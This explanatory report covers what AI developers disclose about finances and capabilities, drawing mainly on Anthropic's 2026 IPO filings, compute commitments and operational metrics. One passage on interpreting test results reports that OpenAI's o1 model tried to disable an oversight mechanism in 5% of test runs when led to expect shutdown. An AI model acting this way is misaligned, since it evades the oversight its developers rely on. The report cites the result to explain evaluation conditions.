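# What AI companies must disclose about their finances and capabilities

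## What is disclosure, and which kinds of claim can be checked?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) report their sales, describe how they guard and use their models, publish test scores and predict what their next systems will do. Investors, customers and governments act on these statements, often without being able to check them at the time. US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to report on their finances, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report on safety. The effectiveness of these requirements depends on whether anyone outside the company could find out that a statement was false.

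Disclosure means giving a specified audience information in a set form. A chief executive's remark in an interview also informs people, but the company chooses its subject, wording and timing. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, O'Reilly (2023) argued for a set form by comparing AI disclosure with accounting. In the United States, an independent board writes detailed accounting rules, a regulator requires companies to report under them, and auditing firms check the results. O'Reilly found nothing like this for AI in 2023. Information came out through research papers, investor calls and whistleblowers, and nobody could compare it across companies or years. O'Reilly proposed starting with the measures that developers already use in-house, much as modern accounting grew out of methods that medieval merchants devised for themselves.

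The comparison works better for sales than for a model's abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. A standard form makes figures comparable only if the method used to produce them is sound.

### Who receives the information

The public is the widest audience for disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues would often put it first, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harm before governments do.

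Investors want material information, meaning anything important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. Once a company offers shares to the public, anyone can read most of what it discloses to investors, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, posts company filings on a free website.

A regulator can also receive information in confidence. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document that a company files before first selling shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The public version followed on 26 October (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). SEC staff could therefore read the draft and question the company about it for almost five months before investors at large could see the filing.

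Finally, outside evaluators test models and may have to keep part of what they learn secret. They can see things that no filing contains, but their findings are hard to interpret without knowing the terms of their work. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to state how long and how deep an evaluator's access was, whether they paid the evaluator, and whether they restricted what it could publish. They cite the research group Epoch's testing of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, to show why such norms matter.

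Experts disagree about which audiences should receive which information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at the developer Google DeepMind, propose sending details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments. They would share information about safety incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards with governments, independent experts and those developers that report in return. They do not include the general public among the recipients. They concede that the categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave well is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

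The case for confidentiality is strongest for training plans, which would help a competitor far more than a journalist, and weaker for accidents that have already hurt someone. It also depends on the government body that receives the information, which Kolt and colleagues say should be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay impartial. They admit that governments still have to build much of this capacity.

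### Private companies, listed companies and audits

A private company, whose shares do not trade on a public exchange, can generally keep its accounts from the public, but a listed company must report regularly. In the United States, the reporting duty can begin slightly before a listing or without one. The SEC's *Public Companies* lists the triggers as a public sale of securities, an investor base above a certain size, or voluntary registration.

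From then on, the company files an annual report with audited accounts, a report with unaudited accounts for each of the first three quarters, and prompt notices of major events such as a change of chief executive. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the financial information in the annual and quarterly reports, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024).

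Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had also filed confidentially for an initial public offering, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Until a company that has filed confidentially publishes its registration document, outsiders have only leaks and whatever the company chooses to announce.

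In an audit, an independent accountant examines the accounts a company's managers have prepared and gives an opinion on whether those accounts present its finances fairly in all material respects. Under *AS 1000*, the basic standard of the PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, the auditor should assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and must gather enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence short of certainty. Assurance, meaning an independent check with a stated scope and level of confidence, is common for accounts but still rare for claims about AI models.

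The regulator does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulatory body has judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

### Records, measurements and forecasts

A company's claims fall into three kinds according to what could prove them wrong. A record is a statement about something that has already happened and that documents or logs can confirm. A measurement is a statement about a present property that depends on a test and its method. A forecast is a statement about the future that nothing available today can confirm. Here is a sample of each:

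- **Record:** "Our revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion."
- **Measurement:** "Our model scores 80% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions."
- **Forecast:** "Our next model will automate AI research."

The revenue figure is Anthropic's and comes from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The other two sentences are invented but typical of the industry. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

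To refute the revenue figure, someone would need contracts, invoices and payments that add up to a different sum under the accounting rules. Usage logs matter too, because most of Anthropic's revenue came from customers' consumption of tokens, the small units of data that a model processes. Anthropic holds all of these records. Each customer has only its own invoices, so the auditor is the only outsider who can test the total.

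The evidence for a quarter's revenue exists within days of the quarter's end, but it reaches people outside the company in stages. Williams notes that press reports in mid-October put revenue for the quarter ending 30 September at $16.8 billion. The amended S-1 of 2 November gave the official figure, which was less than 1% higher. Auditors will normally check those three months only as part of the full-year accounts, in 2027.

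In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). It was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms. The change would make a large difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). With half-yearly reports, investors would have had no official sign of that slowdown until 2027.

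Checking a benchmark score requires a different kind of evidence, a second run of the same test on the same model under the same conditions. A rerun at 79% would not refute the reported score, because a model's answers vary a little from one run to the next, but a rerun at 55% would need an explanation. Proof that the model had seen the questions in training would also weaken the claim, because the score could be accurate and still be a poor measure of the model's ability.

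The developer holds the transcripts and settings of the original run, and the benchmark's maker may hold unpublished questions. Customers can attempt a rerun once the developer releases the model. Before then, or if the model stays in-house, only people the developer gives access to can do so. Testers may also need permission. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, and that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for it.

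Readers need to know the conditions of a test to interpret its result. Bommasani and colleagues quote a result that OpenAI published for its o1 model, which tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of test runs. The testers had led the model to believe that it was being observed and that it would be shut down if it acted on its goal. Without those details, a reader might mistake 5% for the rate in ordinary use, which the test did not measure.

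Nobody has evidence that could refute the sample forecast, because the next model does not exist yet. Even once it exists, people might still dispute the forecast, because it gives no date and "automate" could mean anything from writing most of the code to choosing the research questions. The company would also hold the best evidence, in its records of internal deployment, meaning its use of a model for its own work.

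Outsiders could in principle check today whether the company has grounds for its prediction and believes it, using records of its internal plans and projections. Bommasani and colleagues draw a parallel with oil companies. ExxonMobil's own researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company's public statements treated such projections as speculative. The public had to wait decades to compare the projections with the climate, but anyone with access to ExxonMobil's files could have seen from the start that what it told people differed from what it knew.

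### Four tests of a useful disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues say that information makes a company most transparent when it is available, shareable, legible and verifiable. They don't define these terms, but the rest of their argument supports the following reading. Information is available if it exists and the company has it. It is shareable if the company can release it without undue harm to privacy, security or trade secrets. It is legible if the recipient can understand it, and verifiable if someone outside the company can confirm it.

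| Test | Third-quarter revenue | Benchmark score | "Our next model will automate AI research" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Yes, soon after the quarter ends | Yes, once the developer has run the test | The grounds may exist; the outcome does not |
| Shareable | Yes; a listed company must publish it | The score, yes; unpublished questions, only with a few people | The prediction, yes; plans for the next model are trade secrets |
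| Legible | Yes; accounting rules fix what counts as revenue | Only with the test conditions | Only with a date and a meaning for "automate" |
| Verifiable | Yes, by an auditor with access to the books | Yes, by anyone able to run the same model on the same test | Not yet |

A company can easily fix poor legibility by itself. It could rewrite the forecast as "by the end of 2027 our models will run most of our experiments without human direction" and define "experiment", so that critics could score the prediction. Verifiability is harder to achieve because the company must give outsiders access. This is why Bommasani and colleagues treat publication as only half of an approach they call "trust but verify".

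They think the industry's disclosure habits are so immature that companies could reveal much more with little harm to security or competition. They say companies could publish facts that rivals already know and give sensitive ones to a government that can protect them. They add that companies already produce much of this information for their own use. This argument is persuasive for revenue and test conditions, but less so for a forecast about the next model, which may be based on the research results that a competitor would most like to have.

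### Why finance and technology do not divide the claims

Financial and technical claims both include all three kinds. Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million, while its net loss was $23.3 billion. Nolan traces most of the net loss to a rise in the value of the company's convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. That value was an estimate, because no public market had yet priced the shares. Some capability claims can be proved more firmly than any audit could prove a financial one. If a developer announces that its model has proved a theorem and publishes the proof in a suitable formal language, anyone can run it through a proof-checking program.

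A single figure can also combine a record and a forecast. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Signed contracts can confirm that those commitments exist. Whether Anthropic can afford them is a forecast, because it depends on future revenue. Williams estimates that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending on computing.

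## Which financial facts about AI companies can be verified?

Outsiders got their first detailed view of Anthropic's finances when its S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. Company accounts are the most thoroughly checked claims in the AI industry, but the numbers in a single prospectus vary widely in reliability. Only some are audited, and some depend on estimates of what a share or a computer chip is worth.

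SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Its company-wide figures also cover rockets and satellite internet, so readers can learn little from them about the economics of AI alone. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, and comparing the two companies' filings is most useful where both describe the same contract.

### What the auditors have examined

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does not check the cover-page box for an "emerging growth company", a status that lets smaller businesses file shorter accounts. US rules therefore required three years of audited income statements. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives the revenue for those years as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The net loss for 2025 was $41.97 billion.

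Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim 2026 accounts in Anthropic's amended S-1 of 2 November are unaudited. They show revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, about seven times the total for 2025, so most of the revenue in Anthropic's history is unaudited.

An auditor may still have reviewed those months, because figures can be labeled "unaudited" whether or not they were reviewed. In a review, which is much less thorough than an audit, the accountant questions managers and looks for inconsistent figures, but doesn't normally test invoices or ask customers to confirm what they paid. Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, usually want a review before an offering, and a listed company must get one for each quarterly report.

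The S-1 also came with consents from two auditors and a letter from a former one, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A company needs an auditor's consent to reprint the auditor's opinion in a prospectus, so the two consents probably mean that different firms audited different years. A company that changes auditors must tell investors about any serious disagreement with the former auditor, who then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

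Companies also report measures that they define themselves. These may draw on the accounts, but no accounting standard specifies how to calculate them, and the auditor's opinion does not cover them. Anthropic's include its number of large customers and its "net revenue retention" of about 900%. Under the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then.

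| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Unaudited accounts |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Unaudited accounts |
| Adjusted operating profit, first half of 2026 | $1.62 billion | Company's own measure, calculated from unaudited accounts |
| Run-rate revenue, May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Company's own measure |
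| Customers worth $100,000 or more a year | Over 11,900 | Company's own count |

### Run-rate revenue and recognised revenue

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced that its run-rate revenue had "crossed $47 billion earlier this month" (quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Run-rate revenue is sales over a recent short period, scaled up to a full year. If the period is a month, $47 billion a year means sales of about $3.9 billion in that month. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that companies differ in which figure they scale up. Most use revenue, but some use bookings, which are signed orders that the company has yet to fulfil.

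Recognised revenue is the sales figure in a company's accounts, counted under standard accounting rules as the company delivers goods or services. Anthropic recognised $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.555 billion in the second quarter. Multiplying the second quarter by four gives an annualised figure of $46.2 billion, or $46.4 billion after rounding the quarter to $11.6 billion.

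Anthropic's $47 billion figure from May and $16.3 billion figure from October can both be accurate. The first is a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, and the second is revenue recognised in the first half of 2026. Revenue was growing so fast that annual figures differ widely depending on the period used. In the twelve months to June, Anthropic recognised about $19.7 billion (the 2025 total, less the $1.16 billion from the first half of that year, plus the first half of 2026). Doubling revenue from the first half of 2026 gives $32.6 billion, which is well below the run rate because the first quarter brought in only $4.7 billion.

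The May run rate closely matched second-quarter revenue partly because of timing. May is the middle month of the quarter, and when sales grow steadily, the middle month is close to the quarter's average. A run rate from late June would probably have been well above four times the quarter's revenue. Even so, the match is good evidence that Anthropic did not inflate the May figure by much. Nobody outside the company could have made this comparison in May, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* later made it with preliminary numbers and found "more consistency than these figures usually show".

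A run rate also assumes that customers will keep buying at the same pace. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The $47 billion run rate turned out to be low, since third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion. But a company whose sales had just peaked could produce a misleadingly high figure by annualizing its best month.

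Comparing run rates between companies is even riskier. The Next Web warns that OpenAI's reported figure of more than $40 billion is a run rate and may follow a different method. Methods can differ, for example, in how they count sales through other companies' online marketplaces. Accounting rules determine whether the seller counts the customer's full payment or only what is left after the marketplace takes its share, but a run rate doesn't have to follow those rules. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), the choice affects nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, which comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

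### How a loss of $80 billion fits with a profit of $1.62 billion

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 by one measure and made $1.62 billion by another. The operating result, which is revenue minus the cost of running the business, is between those two figures.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −0.69 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −72.4 |
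| Other items outside operations (the remainder) | −7.7 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that can convert into ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the share price rises to $50, the note is worth $500. A company that carries the note at its current value must then report a debt of $500 instead of $100 and record the $400 increase as a loss, even though it has paid nobody anything. When the investor converts the note, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

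Anthropic's loss therefore grew because investors valued the company more highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts "loss" in quotation marks for this reason and treats the notes as effectively converted. That goes a little too far, since dilution is a real cost to the other owners. But that cost comes from having raised money cheaply in the past, and it provides almost no evidence about whether selling access to Claude is profitable.

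Amazon, a lender that holds some of the notes, recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion to its Anthropic stake in the second quarter, AllMind reports. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that their valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion, almost as much as Anthropic's revenue for the half-year.

Both companies may have followed the rules. Until Anthropic's shares began trading, each company had to estimate the value of its notes from funding rounds, forecasts and the notes' terms. An auditor checks the method, inputs and arithmetic behind such an estimate, often works out a range of reasonable values, and can accept any figure within that range. The range matters here because the sums are so large. The notes' value rose by $72.4 billion in the six months to 30 June, so they were worth at least that much on that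 date. A 10% error would come to more than $7 billion, ten times the operating loss.

The half-year accounts are unaudited, but the same problem affects the audited ones. Anthropic lost $41.97 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. Its operating loss for the first half of that year was $2.1 billion, so running the business can't explain most of the total loss. Much of it is probably another revaluation, and such a figure is imprecise even after an audit.

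Anthropic calculates the $1.62 billion profit by starting with its operating loss of $693 million and leaving out about $2.3 billion of costs, which Nolan identifies as share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The argument for excluding these costs is that they used no cash. The objection to excluding them is stronger for the shares than for the donations, because employees accept shares in place of salary and the company would have to pay them more in cash if it stopped granting shares.

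Charges for matching donations can also turn a quarterly profit into a loss. Anthropic's operating result fell from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo quotes the company attributing the change to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term deals and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

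Cash flow involves fewer estimates. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year, and the company spent $482 million of that on equipment and other long-lived assets, leaving about $3.45 billion. Bank statements can confirm such figures, but a company can temporarily improve them by collecting early from customers or paying suppliers late.

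### How much cash, and how much does Anthropic owe?

Reported figures for Anthropic's cash and short-term investments differ mainly because they refer to different dates. Tully gives $122 billion for 30 June, based on the October filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives $131.9 billion for 30 September ($95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments). Mowshowitz reported $131 billion on 28 October, before the September accounts came out, so his figure probably comes from another part of the October filing or counts slightly different assets.

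The share sale has since made all of these out of date. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed the offering, in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That comes to $93.5 billion before fees, more than the $81.3 billion first reported, because the underwriters used their option to buy another 147 million shares. A private sale of shares closed at the same time.

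Anthropic's spending commitments are much harder to establish. *Fortune* published three different totals within a day of the filing, in articles by Tully, Kahn and Forlini (2026), including *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The first amendment to the filing included a figure of $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) uses a newer figure from the second amendment, of 10 November.

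| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of capacity starting in 2026–27, plus $125–150 billion starting in 2028–31 |
| Tully | $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
| Kahn | $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Cloud computing alone, or with chip leases |
| Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | A rounded overall figure |
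| Rijo | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the second amendment |

Rijo notes that the October filing left the overall total blank, so reporters added up the contracts they could find. Some of their sums are easy to reproduce. Kahn counts $389.9 billion owed to the four largest suppliers, which is the exact sum of $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Kahn's upper figure of $750 billion is probably the sum of $475 billion, a chip lease of $125.2 billion and the top of the range for the later capacity. Tully's total is smaller because it covers only seven contracts.

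Anthropic also kept signing deals, and its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the first amendment. The best current figure is therefore the $900.9 billion in the latest amendment, but it may be incomplete. Sean reports that the table of obligations omits the later capacity, which Google is to supply between 2028 and 2031 at an estimated $125–150 billion. If the total also omits it, Anthropic's plans come to more than $1 trillion.

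Some of Anthropic's commitments are much more binding than others. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum with them, but it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Before the S-1 became public, PitchBook (2026) described a clause that allowed termination of the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. If later deals with SpaceX kept that clause, a large part of the $120.5 billion is closer to planned spending than to a binding obligation.

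Most of these sums do not appear as debts on Anthropic's balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. Under normal accounting rules, a company owes nothing for a service until the supplier provides it. The future payments appear in the notes to the accounts instead.

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that $70.7 billion, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027. The remaining commitments run to 2045. By comparison, Kahn reports that in June customers had contracted for only $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver.

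That comparison makes the position look worse than it is, because most customers pay as they go without committing to future use. It still shows who carries the risk. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. Outsiders can verify the contracts, but not the percentile he gave.

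### When the supplier is also the lender

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in or lends to its own customer. Such deals are legal and common, but they make sales harder to interpret because the supplier's own money may be paying for its products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing power, own part of it and buy its models, and Forlini points out that they also compete with it. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found many of the same companies among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders.

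The contracts filed with the S-1 make it possible to follow one of these deals closely. It involves Broadcom, a chip company. Rijo describes the terms, which work as follows:

1. An Anthropic subsidiary leases computing equipment from Broadcom and owes it a fee every quarter.
2. Under a separate agreement, effective from 31 March 2026, Broadcom commits to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes to cover those fees.
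3. When a fee falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for the amount. The agreement forbids Broadcom to pay out any of the $42 billion in cash, so Anthropic can use the credit only for this rent.
4. The note carries interest at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay the interest as it arises. Each quarter the interest joins the sum it owes.
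5. Anthropic must settle the enlarged debt later.

At 9% interest, compounded quarterly, a $1 billion fee that Anthropic left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Meanwhile, Anthropic can use the chips and keep its cash, so its bank balance looks healthier than its costs would suggest. Broadcom has supplied equipment for which it is still owed money. It earns the rent and a good rate of interest if Anthropic thrives, but if Anthropic fails, it loses both and gets the chips back when demand for them is weak.

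Anyone can read the agreement behind this arrangement on the SEC's website, but it is hard to tell from the accounts how well the arrangement is working. SEC rules let a company black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. According to Rijo, the missing terms include chip prices, several conversion prices and the revenue targets behind some of Google's funding. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on those targets, and some of Anthropic's revenue passes through Google's own marketplace. Without the targets, an outsider cannot tell how close Anthropic is to missing them.

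The evidence does not support the claim that Anthropic's revenue today is just investors' money going round, as sceptics of circular deals sometimes suggest of AI companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was almost twice as much. A year earlier, according to Zinner, it spent about two dollars on computing for every dollar it took in. Thousands of customers with no stake in Anthropic now pay for most of the computing it uses. The worry is better founded for the future, when Anthropic's commitments grow and supplier credit finances more of the chips. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers and lost a great deal when those customers failed.

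### Debts in other companies' accounts

Some of the debt that finances Anthropic's chips belongs to other, little-known companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Augment noted reports before the S-1 that the parties intended to keep this debt off the balance sheet of the company behind the entity.

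US accounting rules now put most leases on the user's balance sheet, but only once the equipment is ready for use and only for the payments the user has promised. The entity's loans stay off the user's balance sheet. Similarly, a guarantor such as Broadcom normally records a liability far smaller than the sum it has guaranteed, until the borrower is likely to default. So $35 billion of debt can depend on Anthropic's rent while no single company's accounts show the whole chain. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece it together from four other companies' filings.

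Comparing both sides' disclosures about a deal is one of the few checks that outsiders can make without special access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* (2026) reported in June, months before Anthropic published any accounts, that SpaceX's filing showed Anthropic paying it $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Anthropic's S-1 gives a total of up to $120.5 billion through 2029. That is more than the monthly rate implies, but the total covers a series of deals signed between May and October, so the two filings do not contradict each other.

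This check often fails because only one side mentions the deal. Cape Fear Advisors identified 18 business ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both sides named each other in only four (Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX). Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a network company. Akamai's filings name Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. Anthropic may have left Akamai out because companies need not describe contracts that are immaterial to them, and the sum, though large for Akamai, is only about 1.3% of Anthropic's commitments.

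Dependence on a few customers is easier to see because accounting rules make a company disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reports, or roughly $8.3 billion. In the S-1, Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules. Only Anthropic has the records to test that estimate, and enforcing the rules would cost it some of that revenue.

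In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, because stress in one area could spread more easily to others. The Bank did not accuse any company of false accounts. Even if each company in a chain reports correctly, lenders can misjudge how much those companies all depend on the same few customers.

### How long does a chip last?

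A company that buys computer chips records their price as a cost spread over the years it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation. If a company buys $100 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly, the annual cost is $33.3 billion over three years or $16.7 billion over six. If the company earns $25 billion a year before this cost, it reports an annual loss of $8.3 billion using the three-year estimate and an annual profit of $8.3 billion using the six-year estimate.

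The company has the same chips, cash and customers in both cases. An auditor can confirm what it paid for the chips and when, but their useful life is a forecast. If the company assumes six years and the chips become worthless after three, it must write off the remaining $50 billion at once.

The main argument for a three-year useful life is that older chips must compete with newer ones. Chipmakers release faster designs almost every year, and each does more work with the same electricity. When data centres are short of power and space, an operator may earn more by replacing an old chip that still works. Heavy use also wears out equipment, and rental prices for older chips can fall steeply once a new generation is plentiful.

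Supporters of a six-year useful life reply that a chip too slow to train the newest model can still be used to answer customers' questions or run smaller models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term computing power than for comparable capacity under its long-term contracts, which suggests that suppliers could rent out almost any working chip. But that evidence comes from a shortage, and the chips that companies are buying now will reach their fourth year in 2030, when supply may have caught up with demand.

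The largest buyers have disagreed about whether to shorten or lengthen the assumed life of their equipment. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, partly citing the faster pace of AI development. In the same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Both companies disclosed the changes, so investors could recalculate their profits using the same assumed life for both.

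The choice of a useful life for chips has so far affected Anthropic's own figures less, because it mostly rents. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips that Anthropic uses in SpaceX's data centres, so SpaceX records their purchase and depreciation, while Anthropic records a running cost. This is one reason Anthropic's spending on equipment looks so small next to SpaceX's. The difference will narrow as Anthropic takes on dedicated data centres, for which it has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and in some cases buys the chips itself. It will then have to choose a useful life for those chips, and its profits will depend on that choice.

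## Which facts about a company's operations can be verified?

An AI company's accounts show how much it spends on computing power, but not how it uses that power. To judge how fast a developer is building its next model and how closely people supervise the work, outsiders need operational facts, such as who uses its unreleased models and how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

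Operational facts concern things that have already happened, but many depend on definitions that the company chooses, so two companies can report very different numbers for similar work. People outside the developer have evidence about only some of these facts.

| Fact | Underlying evidence | Who else holds evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Delivery records and invoices | Chipmakers and cloud companies |
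| Energy use | Electricity meters and bills | Data-centre owners and power companies |
| Division of computing power | Log of the jobs run on each chip | Cloud companies, in part |
| Use of unreleased models | Account permissions and logs of requests | Normally nobody |
| Research that AI performs | Code history, task records and transcripts of AI sessions | Normally nobody |
| Human review | Approvals in the code history and alerts from monitoring systems | Normally nobody |

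### Computing capacity and energy use

A cloud company that rents chips to a developer records what it delivered and when, so an auditor can compare its records with the developer's. The public can't do this for Anthropic because the chip prices are blacked out, and without them nobody can work out how many chips a spending commitment buys.

Adding up different types of chips requires a conversion rate between them, because a new chip can do several times as much work per hour as an old one. Chipmakers publish a maximum speed for each type, which could serve as a common unit if companies agreed to use it.

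The best evidence of a data centre's energy use is the power company's meter readings, which are taken for billing by a company with no stake in how the AI developer looks. These readings also limit what a developer can plausibly claim about its computing capacity. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site that steadily draws that much is unlikely to hold only 20,000 of them.

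It is harder to say which AI company used the energy. Anthropic rents most of its capacity, so the electricity bill goes to the owner of the building, and one meter may cover several tenants. Someone has to estimate each tenant's share, and any figure for a single model's energy use is also an estimate. A monthly bill also doesn't show whether the chips were used to train a new model or to answer customers' requests.

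### How companies divide their computing power

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), and how it allocates computing power, or compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

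Anthropic estimated that from 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). R&D compute excludes the chips that serve customers. If R&D used half of Anthropic's total compute, safety work would have used about 3% of the total.

A single week's figure is also weak evidence of a trend. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute and the company starts a training run that needs another 50, the safety share falls from 6% to 4% even though the company has not cut any safety work. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share is a poor guide to overall safety effort.

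An outsider would need a log of computing jobs to check the 6%. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe such a log as part of a proposal for slowing AI development. Each company would keep a database of all its compute, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for an hour). Each entry would give the type of work, the user, the model and the type of chip. The company would then sort the entries into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals.

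An auditor could check such a log against the number of GPUs the company has. A company with 100,000 GPUs has 16.8 million GPU-hours available in a week. If the log accounts for only 12 million, the company must show that GPUs were idle, broken or used by someone else for the other 4.8 million.

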